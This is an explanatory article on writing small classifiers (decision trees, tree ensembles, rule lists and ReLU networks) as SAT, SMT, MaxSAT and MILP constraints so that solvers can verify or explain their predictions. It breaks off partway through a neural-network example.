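# Logical encodings of small classifiers and what they can verify or explain

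## What does it mean to write a classifier as a logical formula?

A classifier is a function that maps each combination of input values, called features, to one class. A loan model, for example, might take an applicant's income, debts and employment status and return "approve" or "reject". Programs learn classifiers from data in forms such as decision trees, ensembles of trees that vote, neural networks and Bayesian networks. Developers mostly judge a classifier by running it on a sample of inputs. This can expose errors, but it cannot show that a property holds for every possible input, such as that no applicant's outcome depends on gender.

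A logical encoding of a classifier is a set of constraints whose solutions match the classifier's input-output pairs. General-purpose programs called solvers can then search the constraints for an input with some unwanted property, or prove that none exists. Such an encoding is possible because a trained classifier is a fixed function, however it is computed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) make this point in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* for models that compare a computed probability with a threshold. Each input still gets a yes or no, so a formula can express the model's "decision function" without probabilities.

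The running example comes from Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. It has three features with values 0 or 1, and it gives class 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 holds, and class 0 otherwise. To make it concrete, let x1 mean that a loan applicant has a steady job, x2 that the applicant has little debt, and x3 that someone guarantees the loan. Eight inputs are possible:

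| x1 x2 x3 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An instance is a particular input together with its class. For example, the applicant (1,0,0) has a job, debts and no guarantor, and gets class 0.

### From features to indicator variables

Most real features are not 0/1, so an encoding introduces indicator variables, each of which is 1 when a stated condition holds, such as "colour is red" or "petal length is under 2.45", and 0 otherwise. For numeric features, the conditions usually come from the model itself. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a decision tree that compares one number with 2 and 6 and another with −7. The tree gives the same output for any two inputs that fall on the same side of every threshold, so its infinitely many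 inputs reduce to six cells, from three intervals for the first number times two for the second.

Rules about 0/1 variables take the form of clauses. A clause is an "or" of variables or their negations, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses. The clause (¬red ∨ ¬green), where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or", rules out an object that is both red and green.

A categorical feature, one with a list of unordered values, gets one indicator per value. Colour with three values becomes red, green and blue, and these need an exactly-one constraint:

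(red ∨ green ∨ blue), (¬red ∨ ¬green), (¬red ∨ ¬blue), (¬green ∨ ¬blue)

The long clause requires at least one colour, and the short ones rule out any two together. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives the same pattern for a feature with four values. A feature with k values needs one long clause and k(k−1)/2 short ones.

Without the exactly-one constraint, the solver can return objects that cannot exist. For example, suppose a classifier gives class 1 when at least two of the indicators red, green and small are 1. No real object is both red and green, so only small objects can reach class 1. If the formula omits the constraint, a solver asked for a large object in class 1 will return one that is both red and green, which satisfies the formula but doesn't show how the classifier treats any real object.

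*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) contains an example of the opposite impossibility, an object with no colour at all. Its toy forest has two trees, one testing whether a person is white and the other whether the person is black. Both trees give a white person the label ℓ1. The paper's analyser, Silva, treats the two indicators as independent, so it also considers the point (0,0), neither white nor black, where the trees disagree and the vote ties. Because of this tie, it reports the forest as unfair to white people. The verdict happens to be right, since the forest gives black people the other label, but the point used as evidence describes nobody. Restricting each indicator to 0 or 1 and requiring the two to sum to 1 fixes the problem.

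### The running example in six clauses

The encoding uses x1, x2 and x3 for the input, y for the class, and an auxiliary variable a for "x1 and x2". Auxiliary variables represent intermediate results so that later clauses can use them.

| Rule | Clauses |
|---|---|
| a is 1 only if x1 and x2 both are | (¬a ∨ x1), (¬a ∨ x2) |
| a is 1 whenever x1 and x2 both are | (a ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) |
| y is 1 only if a or x3 is | (¬y ∨ a ∨ x3) |
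| y is 1 whenever a or x3 is | (y ∨ ¬a), (y ∨ ¬x3) |

For the input (1,0,0), x2 is 0, so the clause (¬a ∨ x2) requires a to be 0. Since x3 is also 0, (¬y ∨ a ∨ x3) then requires y to be 0. The other four clauses also hold, and the solution gives class 0, which matches the table of inputs. For (1,1,0), the clause (a ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) holds only if a is 1, and (y ∨ ¬a) then requires y to be 1. Of the 32 possible assignments to the five variables, eight satisfy all six clauses, one for each input.

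A function this small doesn't need the auxiliary variable, since four clauses over x1, x2, x3 and y would encode it. Auxiliary variables can save many clauses in larger functions. Consider a function that is 1 when both features are 1 in at least one of 20 separate pairs. A CNF without auxiliary variables needs over a million clauses, because it needs one for every way of picking one feature from each pair. With one auxiliary variable per pair, 81 clauses are enough.

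According to Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, an encoding with auxiliary variables is correct when every input extends to at least one solution with the right class and no solution pairs an input with the wrong class. "Every input" here means every input that can occur, so an encoding can still be correct if an exactly-one constraint rules out objects that are both red and green.

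A formula can break this condition by losing correct solutions or by gaining wrong ones, and the first error is harder to detect. Suppose the clause (¬x3) is added to the example by mistake. The formula then excludes all applicants with a guarantor, and a solver will prove that nobody gets the loan without a steady job. The proof is valid for the formula, but its conclusion is false for the classifier, and the solver's output gives no sign of the error. Suppose instead that the clause (a ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) is left out. Then (1,1,0) has an extra solution with a = 0 and y = 0, and a solver may return it as an example of a rejected applicant, although the model approves the loan. Running the classifier once on (1,1,0) reveals the error. Extra solutions can prevent the solver from proving a true statement, but they cannot make a false one provable as long as all the correct solutions remain.

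### Four kinds of solver

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys the formal frameworks that researchers apply to trained models. Four of these frameworks recur throughout this subject.

A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula, normally in CNF, and either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. It can take the six clauses above without any conversion.

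An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, so it accepts a condition such as "petal length < 2.45" directly.

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver works on linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Clauses translate directly into these constraints. For example, (¬a ∨ x1) becomes (1 − a) + x1 ≥ 1, which simplifies to a ≤ x1. The weighted sums that neural networks compute are already linear, so they need no translation.

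A MaxSAT solver takes hard clauses, which must hold, and weighted soft clauses, and finds a solution that minimizes the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. To find the smallest change that gets the rejected applicant's loan approved, we make the six clauses and y = 1 hard, and the applicant's values x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 soft, with equal weights. The best solution violates one soft clause, either by removing the debt or by adding a guarantor.

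The choice of encoding tends to depend on the type of model. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva use MaxSAT for boosted trees in their experiments, with the leaf scores as weights, and MILP for neural networks.

### One-way and two-way constraints

The rules for a apply in both directions. If a is 1, then x1 and x2 are both 1, and if x1 and x2 are both 1, then a is 1. Some encodings need both directions, while others need only one. The terms for this difference are easy to confuse.

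*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) defines indicator and reified constraints. An indicator constraint, written z → C, requires a constraint C to hold if a 0/1 variable z has a given value. A reified constraint, written z ↔ C, requires z to be 1 if and only if C holds. It is therefore equivalent to two indicator constraints, z → C and ¬z → ¬C.

Let C be "petal length is at most 2.45". Under the one-way version, a flower with z = 1 must have a short petal, but a flower with a petal length of 1.4 may have z = 0, because nothing forces z to be 1. Only the two-way version makes z equal 1 exactly when C holds. An indicator *variable* must have this property, so it needs a *reified* constraint, and an indicator constraint is not enough. The literature does not always keep these terms separate. The entry *Reified constraint* in the Global Constraint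 Catalogue notes that linear programmers often call the extra variable of a reified constraint an indicator variable. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents a small model as a set of "indicator" constraints, three of which carry a two-way arrow.

Solvers accept different kinds of constraints. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, takes indicator constraints but not reified ones, so Kovásznai and colleagues split each reified constraint into two indicator constraints. The negated half needs a strict "less than", which Gurobi lacks. For sums of whole numbers, "less than c" can be written as "at most c − 1". Real numbers have no next value down, so the encoder has to pick a small gap to subtract from c instead.

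The big-M constraint is an older way to write the one-way switch: petal length ≤ 2.45 + M(1 − z), where M is a large constant. When z = 1, the 2.45 bound applies, and when z = 0, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint excludes nothing. According to *Indicator Constraints*, a documentation page for the AIMMS modelling software, big-M formulations are sometimes unstable, and indicator constraints exist mainly to avoid that.

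An encoding sometimes needs only one direction of the equivalence. In *Half Reification and Flattening*, Feydy, Somogyi and Stuckey argue that constraint solvers should build on this one-way, or half-reified, form. The two-way form makes a solver also reason about the negation of C, which is hard for complicated constraints, and often tracks information that no other constraint uses. By their test, the one-way form is enough when the condition is in a positive context, meaning that replacing it with "true" never removes a solution.

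Suppose we keep only the three "only if" clauses from the running example, (¬a ∨ x1), (¬a ∨ x2) and (¬y ∨ a ∨ x3). Any solution with y = 1 is still a real class-1 input, and every class-1 input still has such a solution, so a search for approved applicants still works. But solutions with y = 0 no longer identify class-0 inputs, because setting a and y to 0 satisfies all three clauses for every input. A search for rejected applicants could therefore return people the model approves. Whether the shorter encoding is safe depends on the question, so an encoder who wants to use one formula for several questions should keep both directions.

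### Forcing as the absence of a counterexample

Nearly every query about a classifier reduces to an entailment check, which tests whether B holds whenever A does. The solver searches for a solution in which A holds and B fails. Any such solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, A entails B.

To check whether a guarantor forces approval, we add x3 = 1 and y = 0 to the six clauses. This violates (y ∨ ¬x3), so no solution exists, which proves that all four inputs with x3 = 1 are approved. To check whether a steady job forces approval, we add x1 = 1 and y = 0 instead. Then (y ∨ ¬x3) forces x3 = 0, (y ∨ ¬a) forces a = 0, and (a ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) forces x2 = 0. These values satisfy all the clauses, so the solver returns (1,0,0), an applicant with a job and debts who is not approved. A steady job therefore does not force approval.

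Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use this check to explain single predictions, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the same query for gradient-boosted trees: the model's formula, the feature values to hold fixed, and the negated prediction. Other properties differ only in what joins the formula:

| Claim to prove | What the solver gets besides the classifier's formula |
|---|---|
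| Some feature values guarantee the class | those values, and a different class |
| No small change flips the prediction | a limit on the distance from the given input, and a different class |
| A protected attribute never matters | a second copy of the formula, with an input that differs only in that attribute, and a different class |
| Two classifiers always agree | the other classifier's formula on the same input, and a different class |

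In each row, "no solution" proves the claim.

If no solution satisfies A, then A forces every conclusion. For example, if an input can't be both red and green, a check that starts from "red and green" will confirm any conclusion. Explanations of an actual instance avoid this problem because the instance itself satisfies A.

The other mistake is to join the exactly-one constraints to the class formula with "and" and then check whether a feature value forces the combined formula. Choi and colleagues take two features X and Y with three values each and a classifier that gives class 1 when X = x1 or Y = y1. Setting X = x1 settles the class, but it does not force the combined formula, because an assignment with X = x1 can still violate the constraints by giving Y two values at once. The correct check is whether X = x1 forces "if the exactly-one constraints hold, then class 1". The solver query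 then keeps the constraints as assumptions alongside A and negates only the claim about the class. The mistake produces needlessly long explanations. In one example from *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, building the constraint into the decision function yields a single reason that lists five values the instance has and every value it lacks.

### What an encoding adds to enumeration

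When the set of inputs is finite, none of this is necessary in principle. Running the classifier on every input and storing the results in a table turns any question about its behaviour into a search through that table. For the loan example, the table has only eight columns, so a reader can answer every question above at a glance.

Listing every input becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Thirty binary features give 2³⁰ inputs, about a billion, which would take a tolerable 18 minutes or so at a million predictions per second. Sixty features give about 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take the same machine more than 36,000 years. With unbounded or real-valued features, the list never ends. For example, a small model from Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva takes any two integers and gives class 2 only if both are at most zero. A few lines of constraints can show that a first value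 of 3 guarantees class 1, which no enumeration of integer pairs can do.

The size of an encoding grows with the classifier's description, which is usually far smaller than its table. The solver can then rule out large blocks of inputs in one step, as it did with the four applicants who had guarantors, but this is not guaranteed. Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time on the worst cases. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hardness has not made such problems hopeless in practice, because MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware combined.

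### Origins

Researchers used logical descriptions to reason about systems before they applied the method to learned models. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, describes a device as a set of logical sentences that specify how each part behaves when it works. In Reiter's example, an adder circuit with five gates receives the inputs 1, 0, 1 and gives two wrong outputs. This observation contradicts the sentences combined with the assumption that every gate works. A diagnosis is a minimal set of gates whose failure would remove the contradiction, and the adder has three such sets. Reiter also notes that consistency is undecidable for first-order logic in general but decidable for Boolean circuits.

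In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, which dates from 2003, Chan and Darwiche (2012) applied this style of reasoning to a learned type of model. They asked, among other things, whether two Bayesian networks define the same classifier. They noted that enumeration can answer such questions but is often infeasible, so they converted naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest kind of Bayesian network classifier, into decision diagrams. One of their networks combines three pregnancy tests and starts from a prior probability of 0.87. They showed that any prior from 0.684 up to, but not including, 0.970 leaves all its decisions unchanged.

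Two groups then independently developed explanations of individual predictions in 2018 and 2019. In mid-2018 Shih and colleagues compiled Bayesian network classifiers into diagrams and read off minimal sets of feature values that suffice for a decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead kept the model as constraints and called a solver for each question. Marques-Silva confirms that the two groups' definitions of an explanation are equivalent. The field's methods still divide into those that compile the model once and those that call a solver each time.

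## How are decision trees and tree ensembles written as constraints?

A decision tree is already close to a logical formula. It classifies an input through a series of yes/no tests, such as "is petal length under 2.45?". Each answer selects the next test, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the result. Every path from the root to a leaf is therefore an if-then rule, with the answers along the path as its conditions and the leaf's result as its conclusion. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that an input satisfies exactly one such rule in a single tree, and one rule per tree in an ensemble.

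An encoding of a tree ensemble must describe the trees and add up their results. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) treats three common kinds of ensemble alike by giving every leaf a class and a weight. The score of a class is the total weight of its leaves that the input reaches, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest score.

| Ensemble | Class of a leaf | Weight of a leaf |
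|---|---|---|
| Random forest with majority vote | the class the tree votes for | 1 |
| Boosted trees | the one class to which the whole tree belongs | a learned score, which may be negative |
| Random forest with weighted vote | one copy of the tree per class | the probability the leaf gives that class |

A random forest trains each tree on a different sample of the data. Boosting trains trees in sequence, and each new tree compensates for the errors of the earlier ones.

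The main example is a small boosted model for the Iris dataset, which records petal and sepal length and width for three species of iris. The model has six trees, two per species. The table lists every path with its score in each tree that contains it. The two setosa trees have the same paths, and so do the two virginica trees.

| Path | Conditions | Class | Score in first tree | Score in second tree |
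|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | petal length < 2.45 | setosa | 0.42762 | 0.29522 |
| p2 | petal length ≥ 2.45 | setosa | −0.21853 | −0.19674 |
| p3 | petal length < 4.75 | virginica | −0.21869 | −0.19776 |
| p4 | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | virginica | 0.08182 | 0.08067 |
| p5 | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | virginica | 0.42282 | 0.30170 |
| p6 | sepal width < 2.95, petal width < 1.7 | versicolor | 0.36131 | – |
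| p7 | sepal width < 2.95, petal width ≥ 1.7 | versicolor | −0.18947 | – |
| p8 | sepal width < 2.95, petal length < 4.85 | versicolor | – | 0.27994 |
| p9 | sepal width < 2.95, petal length ≥ 4.85 | versicolor | – | −0.11330 |
| p10 | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length < 3 | versicolor | −0.21356 | −0.18999 |
| p11 | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length ≥ 3 | versicolor | −0.03830 | −0.02829 |

A flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2 follows p1, p3 and p10. Setosa therefore scores 0.72284, versicolor −0.40355 and virginica −0.41645, so the model predicts setosa. The rest of the encoding is for checking whether this flower's petal length guarantees that prediction whatever the other three measurements are.

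### Thresholds and intervals

The first step in writing the constraints is to collect every threshold that the trees use for each feature. Petal length has four (2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85), while sepal width and petal width have one each. No tree tests sepal length, so it cannot affect the result.

Each threshold gets an indicator variable. For petal length, let b1 mean "under 2.45", b2 "under 3", b3 "under 4.75" and b4 "under 4.85". The four thresholds divide the possible lengths into five intervals, which get indicators i1 to i5. The constraints are:

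| Purpose | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Put the thresholds in order | b1 → b2, b2 → b3, b3 → b4 |
| Define the intervals | i1 ↔ b1, i2 ↔ (¬b1 ∧ b2), i3 ↔ (¬b2 ∧ b3), i4 ↔ (¬b3 ∧ b4), i5 ↔ ¬b4 |
| Require some interval | i1 ∨ i2 ∨ i3 ∨ i4 ∨ i5 |

The threshold variables describe the tests in the trees, and the interval variables describe a given flower. For example, a petal length of 1.4 becomes i1 = 1. A feature with a single threshold needs only one variable for both purposes.

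Four 0/1 variables have sixteen combinations, and the ordering constraints leave five, one per interval. Without these constraints, the solver could set b1 = 1 and b3 = 0, which describes a petal both shorter than 2.45 and at least 4.75 long. In the Iris model, setosa scores 0.72284 with i1 = 1, but this impossible petal can also follow p5, where virginica scores 0.72452. The solver would then wrongly report that petal length 1.4 does not guarantee setosa, with the impossible petal as its counterexample.

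As in a single tree, replacing exact values with intervals preserves the prediction, because two inputs in the same intervals get the same result on every test. The Iris model therefore has only 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 distinct combinations of intervals. The solver can turn any solution back into a flower's measurements by picking a value from each interval. A fact proved about the prediction for petal length 1.4 also holds for every petal length under 2.45.

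This argument can fail if the encoding mishandles values that equal a threshold or features that take only whole numbers. XGBoost, the program that trained the Iris model, tests whether a value is less than the threshold, so a petal length of exactly 2.45 belongs to the second interval. Scikit-learn, another popular library, tests whether the value is at most the threshold, so its intervals include their upper ends. If a feature takes only whole numbers, the interval between thresholds of 2.3 and 2.6 contains no possible value, so the encoder must exclude it or the solver may return an input that cannot occur.

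### Paths

Each path becomes a conjunction of threshold variables, tied to a path indicator by a two-way constraint. If w stands for "petal width under 1.7", the virginica paths are

p3 ↔ b3, p4 ↔ (¬b3 ∧ w), p5 ↔ (¬b3 ∧ ¬w).

Trees that contain the same path can share its indicator. Izza and colleagues report that such shared paths are common in XGBoost models. The six Iris trees together have 18 leaves but need only the 11 indicators in the table.

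The encoding also requires exactly one path indicator per tree to be 1, for example p3 + p4 + p5 = 1. This already follows from the two-way constraints, because the conditions of a tree's paths cover every case and never overlap, but stating it lets the solver use it immediately. The requirement is essential if the encoding keeps only the implications from conditions to paths, because the solver could otherwise set both p3 and p5 to 1 and count two leaves of the same tree toward virginica.

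The number of paths can double with each level of tests, so a tree of depth 6 can have 64 paths. Forests with shallow trees are therefore much easier to encode than forests with deep ones.

### Majority votes

The encoding of a majority-vote forest only needs to count votes. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives each tree one vote variable per class. Each path implies a vote for the class at its leaf, and exactly one vote variable per tree is 1.

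As in every entailment check, the solver looks for a counterexample, here an input for which some rival class beats the predicted one. Ties matter here. Izza and Marques-Silva give a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed order. Suppose there are n trees, and count the trees that vote for the rival plus the trees that do not vote for the predicted class. The rival wins if this count reaches

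- n, when the rival comes earlier in the order, so that a tie is enough;
- n + 1, when the rival comes later and needs strictly more votes.

These are cardinality constraints, which limit how many of a set of 0/1 variables are 1.

A three-tree Iris forest from Izza and colleagues shows the difference:

| Tree | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sepal length ≤ 5.55 and sepal width > 2.75 | sepal length ≤ 5.55 and sepal width ≤ 2.75, or sepal length > 5.55 and petal width ≤ 1.55 | sepal length > 5.55 and petal width > 1.55 |
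| 2 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | petal width > 0.75 and petal length ≤ 4.75 | petal width > 0.75 and petal length > 4.75 |
| 3 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | petal width > 0.75 and ≤ 1.65 | petal width > 1.65 |

A flower with sepal length 5.0, sepal width 3.0, petal length 4.0 and petal width 1.8 gets one vote for each species. Setosa comes first in the order, so it wins the tie. Versicolor would need a count of 4 to beat setosa, but its one vote plus the two trees that do not vote for setosa give only 3.

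If petal width is fixed at 0.2 and the other features can take any value, trees 2 and 3 both vote for setosa. No rival can then get more than one vote, and the solver finds no solution in which setosa loses, so a petal width of 0.2 is enough to guarantee setosa in this forest. Izza and colleagues end their constraints for a flower in this forest with the condition that setosa gets at least two votes, but the check needs the opposite condition, that setosa loses.

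With two classes, counting the votes for one is enough, because the remaining votes go to the other. A rival that loses ties needs more than half the votes, and a rival that wins ties needs n/2, rounded up if n is odd. The heart-disease example in Izza and Marques-Silva has three trees, two of which predict that a patient is ill. "Not ill" comes first in the order, so it wins ties and needs at least two votes. The 2026 paper prints the formula with n/2 rounded down, which would lower the requirement to one vote. One tree already votes "not ill" for this patient, so the solver would return the same patient as a counterexample to the prediction of "ill". The experiments in that paper use 100 trees, for which both ways of rounding give 50.

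A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the encoder must also translate the vote count into clauses. One method adds a sorting circuit, whose auxiliary variables list the votes with all the 1s first. The 51st output is then 1 exactly when at least 51 votes are 1, so the single clause (s51) enforces that minimum.

With K classes, comparing the predicted class with each rival separately takes K − 1 cardinality constraints. Izza and Marques-Silva reduce these to two, one for rivals before the predicted class in the class order and one for rivals after it. Selector variables determine which rival's votes are used in each comparison. A dummy that always wins can replace the rival in either group, but not both, so at least one real rival must beat the predicted class.

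### Weighted votes

In scikit-learn's random forests, each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities across trees instead of counting votes. Izza and colleagues handle this by making one copy of each tree per class, with that class's probabilities as weights. The copies have identical paths, so they can share path indicators. The encoding can use sums instead of averages because dividing by the number of trees never changes which class scores highest.

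The two voting rules can disagree even when the trees are identical. The weighted version of the three-tree forest has the same tests as the table above. For the flower with one vote per species, the forest's leaves give setosa a total of 1.00, versicolor 1.05 and virginica 0.95. Majority voting with the tie rule returns setosa, but the weighted vote returns versicolor. Someone who encodes a scikit-learn forest as a majority vote would therefore prove statements about a different classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva changed the library's code so that it counted votes in their majority-vote experiments.

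Encoding weighted forests and boosted trees requires comparing weighted sums, as in "virginica's score is at least setosa's". An SMT solver can handle this comparison directly as arithmetic. In pure Boolean logic, it becomes a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which is an inequality over a weighted sum of 0/1 variables. Translating such a constraint into clauses can produce a very large number of them when it has many different real weights.

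### The MaxSAT objective

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) turns the inequality into an objective. The thresholds, intervals and paths remain hard clauses, and the solver maximizes the rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. If the maximum is negative, the rival cannot score as high as the predicted class.

For virginica against setosa, the weights from the two trees of each class add up to

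−0.41645·p3 + 0.16249·p4 + 0.72452·p5 − 0.72284·p1 + 0.41527·p2.

MaxSAT needs positive weights, so the encoder rewrites each negative term with the identity −w·p = w·(¬p) − w. This gives five soft clauses:

| Soft clause | ¬p1 | p2 | ¬p3 | p4 | p5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.72284 | 0.41527 | 0.41645 | 0.16249 | 0.72452 |

The two rewritten terms leave a constant, −0.72284 − 0.41645 = −1.13929, which the encoder must add to the weight of the satisfied clauses. With petal length 1.4, p1 and p3 are 1 and the other three are 0, so none of the five soft clauses is satisfied. Their satisfied weight is therefore 0, and the objective is −1.13929. Without the constant, the objective could never be negative, so the method could not prove any guarantee.

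Versicolor is the more serious rival. Its score depends on sepal width and petal width, which are still free:

| Sepal width | Petal width | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| < 2.95 | < 1.7 | 0.72284 | 0.64125 | −0.41645 |
| < 2.95 | ≥ 1.7 | 0.72284 | 0.09047 | −0.41645 |
| ≥ 2.95 | either | 0.72284 | −0.40355 | −0.41645 |

Versicolor's highest possible score is 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, so the maximum of the second objective is −0.08159. Both maxima are negative, so a petal length of 1.4 guarantees a prediction of setosa.

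A check fails if we fix the other three measurements and leave petal length free, because the solver can then choose a petal length of 5. Setosa's score drops to −0.41527 and virginica's rises to 0.16249, so the objective is 0.57776 and the flower is a counterexample.

A model with K classes needs up to K − 1 such optimizations. All of them must be negative to prove a guarantee, and a single positive one disproves it. In the Iris example, the result for virginica alone would leave open whether versicolor could win. Izza and colleagues wrongly treat one negative objective as sufficient in one passage, but their algorithm is correct. A positive objective shows that the prediction changes, but not that this rival wins, since a third class may score higher still.

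An objective of exactly zero means a tie, which the algorithm counts as a counterexample even if the model's tie rule would keep the original class. This treatment of ties can make the algorithm miss a true guarantee, but it can't make it accept a false one.

Only the sign of the maximum matters, so the solver can often stop before finding the exact value. It can stop when it finds a solution with a non-negative value, which means the guarantee fails, or when it proves an upper bound below zero, which rules out that rival.

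### The three versions compared

| | SMT | SAT | MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | all three kinds | majority vote | all three kinds |
| Variables | 0/1 thresholds, a number per tree and per class | 0/1 thresholds, intervals and votes, plus auxiliary variables for counting | 0/1 thresholds, intervals and paths |
| Trees | each path implies its tree's score | each path implies a vote, with one vote per tree | each path has a two-way constraint, with one path per tree |
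| Result | sums and comparisons | cardinality constraints | one objective per rival |

The SMT version is the shortest. For the six Iris trees, it needs 15 variables: six thresholds, six tree scores and three class scores. The constraints are 18 path rules, three sums and the final comparison. If the thresholds remain arithmetic conditions, the solver infers their order, but if plain 0/1 variables replace them, the encoding must include the ordering constraints again.

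The MaxSAT version of the same trees has 22 variables, six for thresholds, five for intervals and eleven for paths. With pairwise clauses for "exactly one", it takes 66 hard clauses, plus the two objectives. The size gap between the SMT and MaxSAT versions widens in larger models. For the largest model that Ignatiev and colleagues report, the SMT version has 2,292 variables and 5,771 constraints, while the MaxSAT version has 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses. The MaxSAT version was still usually faster to solve, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

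Other encodings avoid some of this translation. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a language of logical rules with built-in counting and summing, so the encoder can state a vote directly. *Calculating Sufficient Reasons for Random Forest Classifiers* uses a SAT solver to list the combinations of leaves that some input can reach together and adds them to the formula one at a time, instead of encoding scikit-learn's voting function.

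### Decision lists and rule ensembles

Some classifiers consist of rules that do not come from a tree. A decision list tries its rules in order and applies the first one that matches, with a default rule at the end. An example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, has two rules and a default:

1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the class is negative.
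2. Otherwise, if x3 is not 1, the class is positive.
3. Otherwise, the class is negative.

The encoding must include the order of the rules. The second rule applies only if its condition holds and the first rule does not match, so "x3 is not 1" alone does not imply the positive class. In a long list, an auxiliary variable for "no rule has matched yet" avoids repeating the earlier conditions at every step.

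The order of the rules also makes a decision list harder to read than it looks. When all features are 1, the first rule gives the negative class, and x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are enough to guarantee it. The value x3 = 1 alone also guarantees it, even though the first rule does not mention x3, because only the second rule can give the positive class and it cannot apply when x3 = 1. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding such guarantees is NP-hard for decision lists, whereas it takes polynomial time for single trees.

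The rules in a rule ensemble are unordered. Every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to a class, and a default rule always contributes. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, adapt the MaxSAT encoding by replacing each path indicator with an indicator for whether a rule applies. Because several rules can apply at once, the encoding drops the exactly-one constraints. The developer sets the number of rules in advance, and making the rules longer does not multiply their number the way making a tree deeper multiplies its paths.

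The paper's Iris example shows why the check is useful. For the flower with petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, the rules give setosa 0.07090, versicolor −0.50248 and virginica −0.38136. Guaranteeing setosa requires both petal length and petal width, although the paper states that petal length alone is enough, as it is in a tree ensemble for the same data. Two other rules add 0.38542 and 0.27310 to virginica when petal width exceeds 1.75, so a flower with petal length 1.4 and petal width 2 would score 0.27716 for virginica and only 0.07090 for setosa. The MaxSAT objective has a maximum of 0.20626, the difference between these two scores, and this positive value shows that petal length alone does not guarantee setosa.

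Hu and colleagues also develop a version without an objective. The check only has to determine whether another class's score can reach that of the predicted class, so they write the comparison as a pseudo-Boolean constraint, translate it into clauses and run an ordinary SAT solver. This brings back the inequality that the MaxSAT method had removed. Their pseudo-Boolean constraints take integer coefficients, so the encoder has to scale the learned weights and round them to a chosen precision. A guarantee for the rounded weights holds for the original ones only if rounding cannot change the predicted class.

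## How are small neural networks written as constraints?

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer usually computes one weighted sum per class without an activation function, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum.

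For a MILP solver, only the ReLU needs translation. Its output equals either its input or 0. Both rules are linear, and a 0/1 variable can record which one applies.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes the sum v = 2x1 − 3x2 + 1. The sum ranges from −2 at (0,1) to 3 at (1,0). The output y should be the larger of 0 and v.

### Two encodings of one neuron

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, split the sum into a positive part y and a negative part s, called a slack variable:

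v = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0

This alone does not determine the output. At (1,0), where v = 3, the solver could choose y = 3 and s = 0, but also y = 4 and s = 1, or any other pair that differs by 3. One of the two parts must therefore be 0, and two indicator constraints enforce this:

z = 1 → y ≤ 0, z = 0 → s ≤ 0

At (1,0), z = 1 would require y = 0 and s = −3, which violates s ≥ 0. So z = 0, s = 0 and y = 3. At (0,1), z = 0 would require y = −2, so z = 1, s = 2 and y = 0.

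Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use big-M constraints instead. Their version needs no slack variable, but it needs a lower and an upper bound on the sum, here −2 and 3:

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v + 2(1 − a), y ≤ 3a

| Input | v | a | Lower limits on y | Upper limits on y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3 | 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 |
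| (1,0) | 3 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 5 and 0 | impossible |
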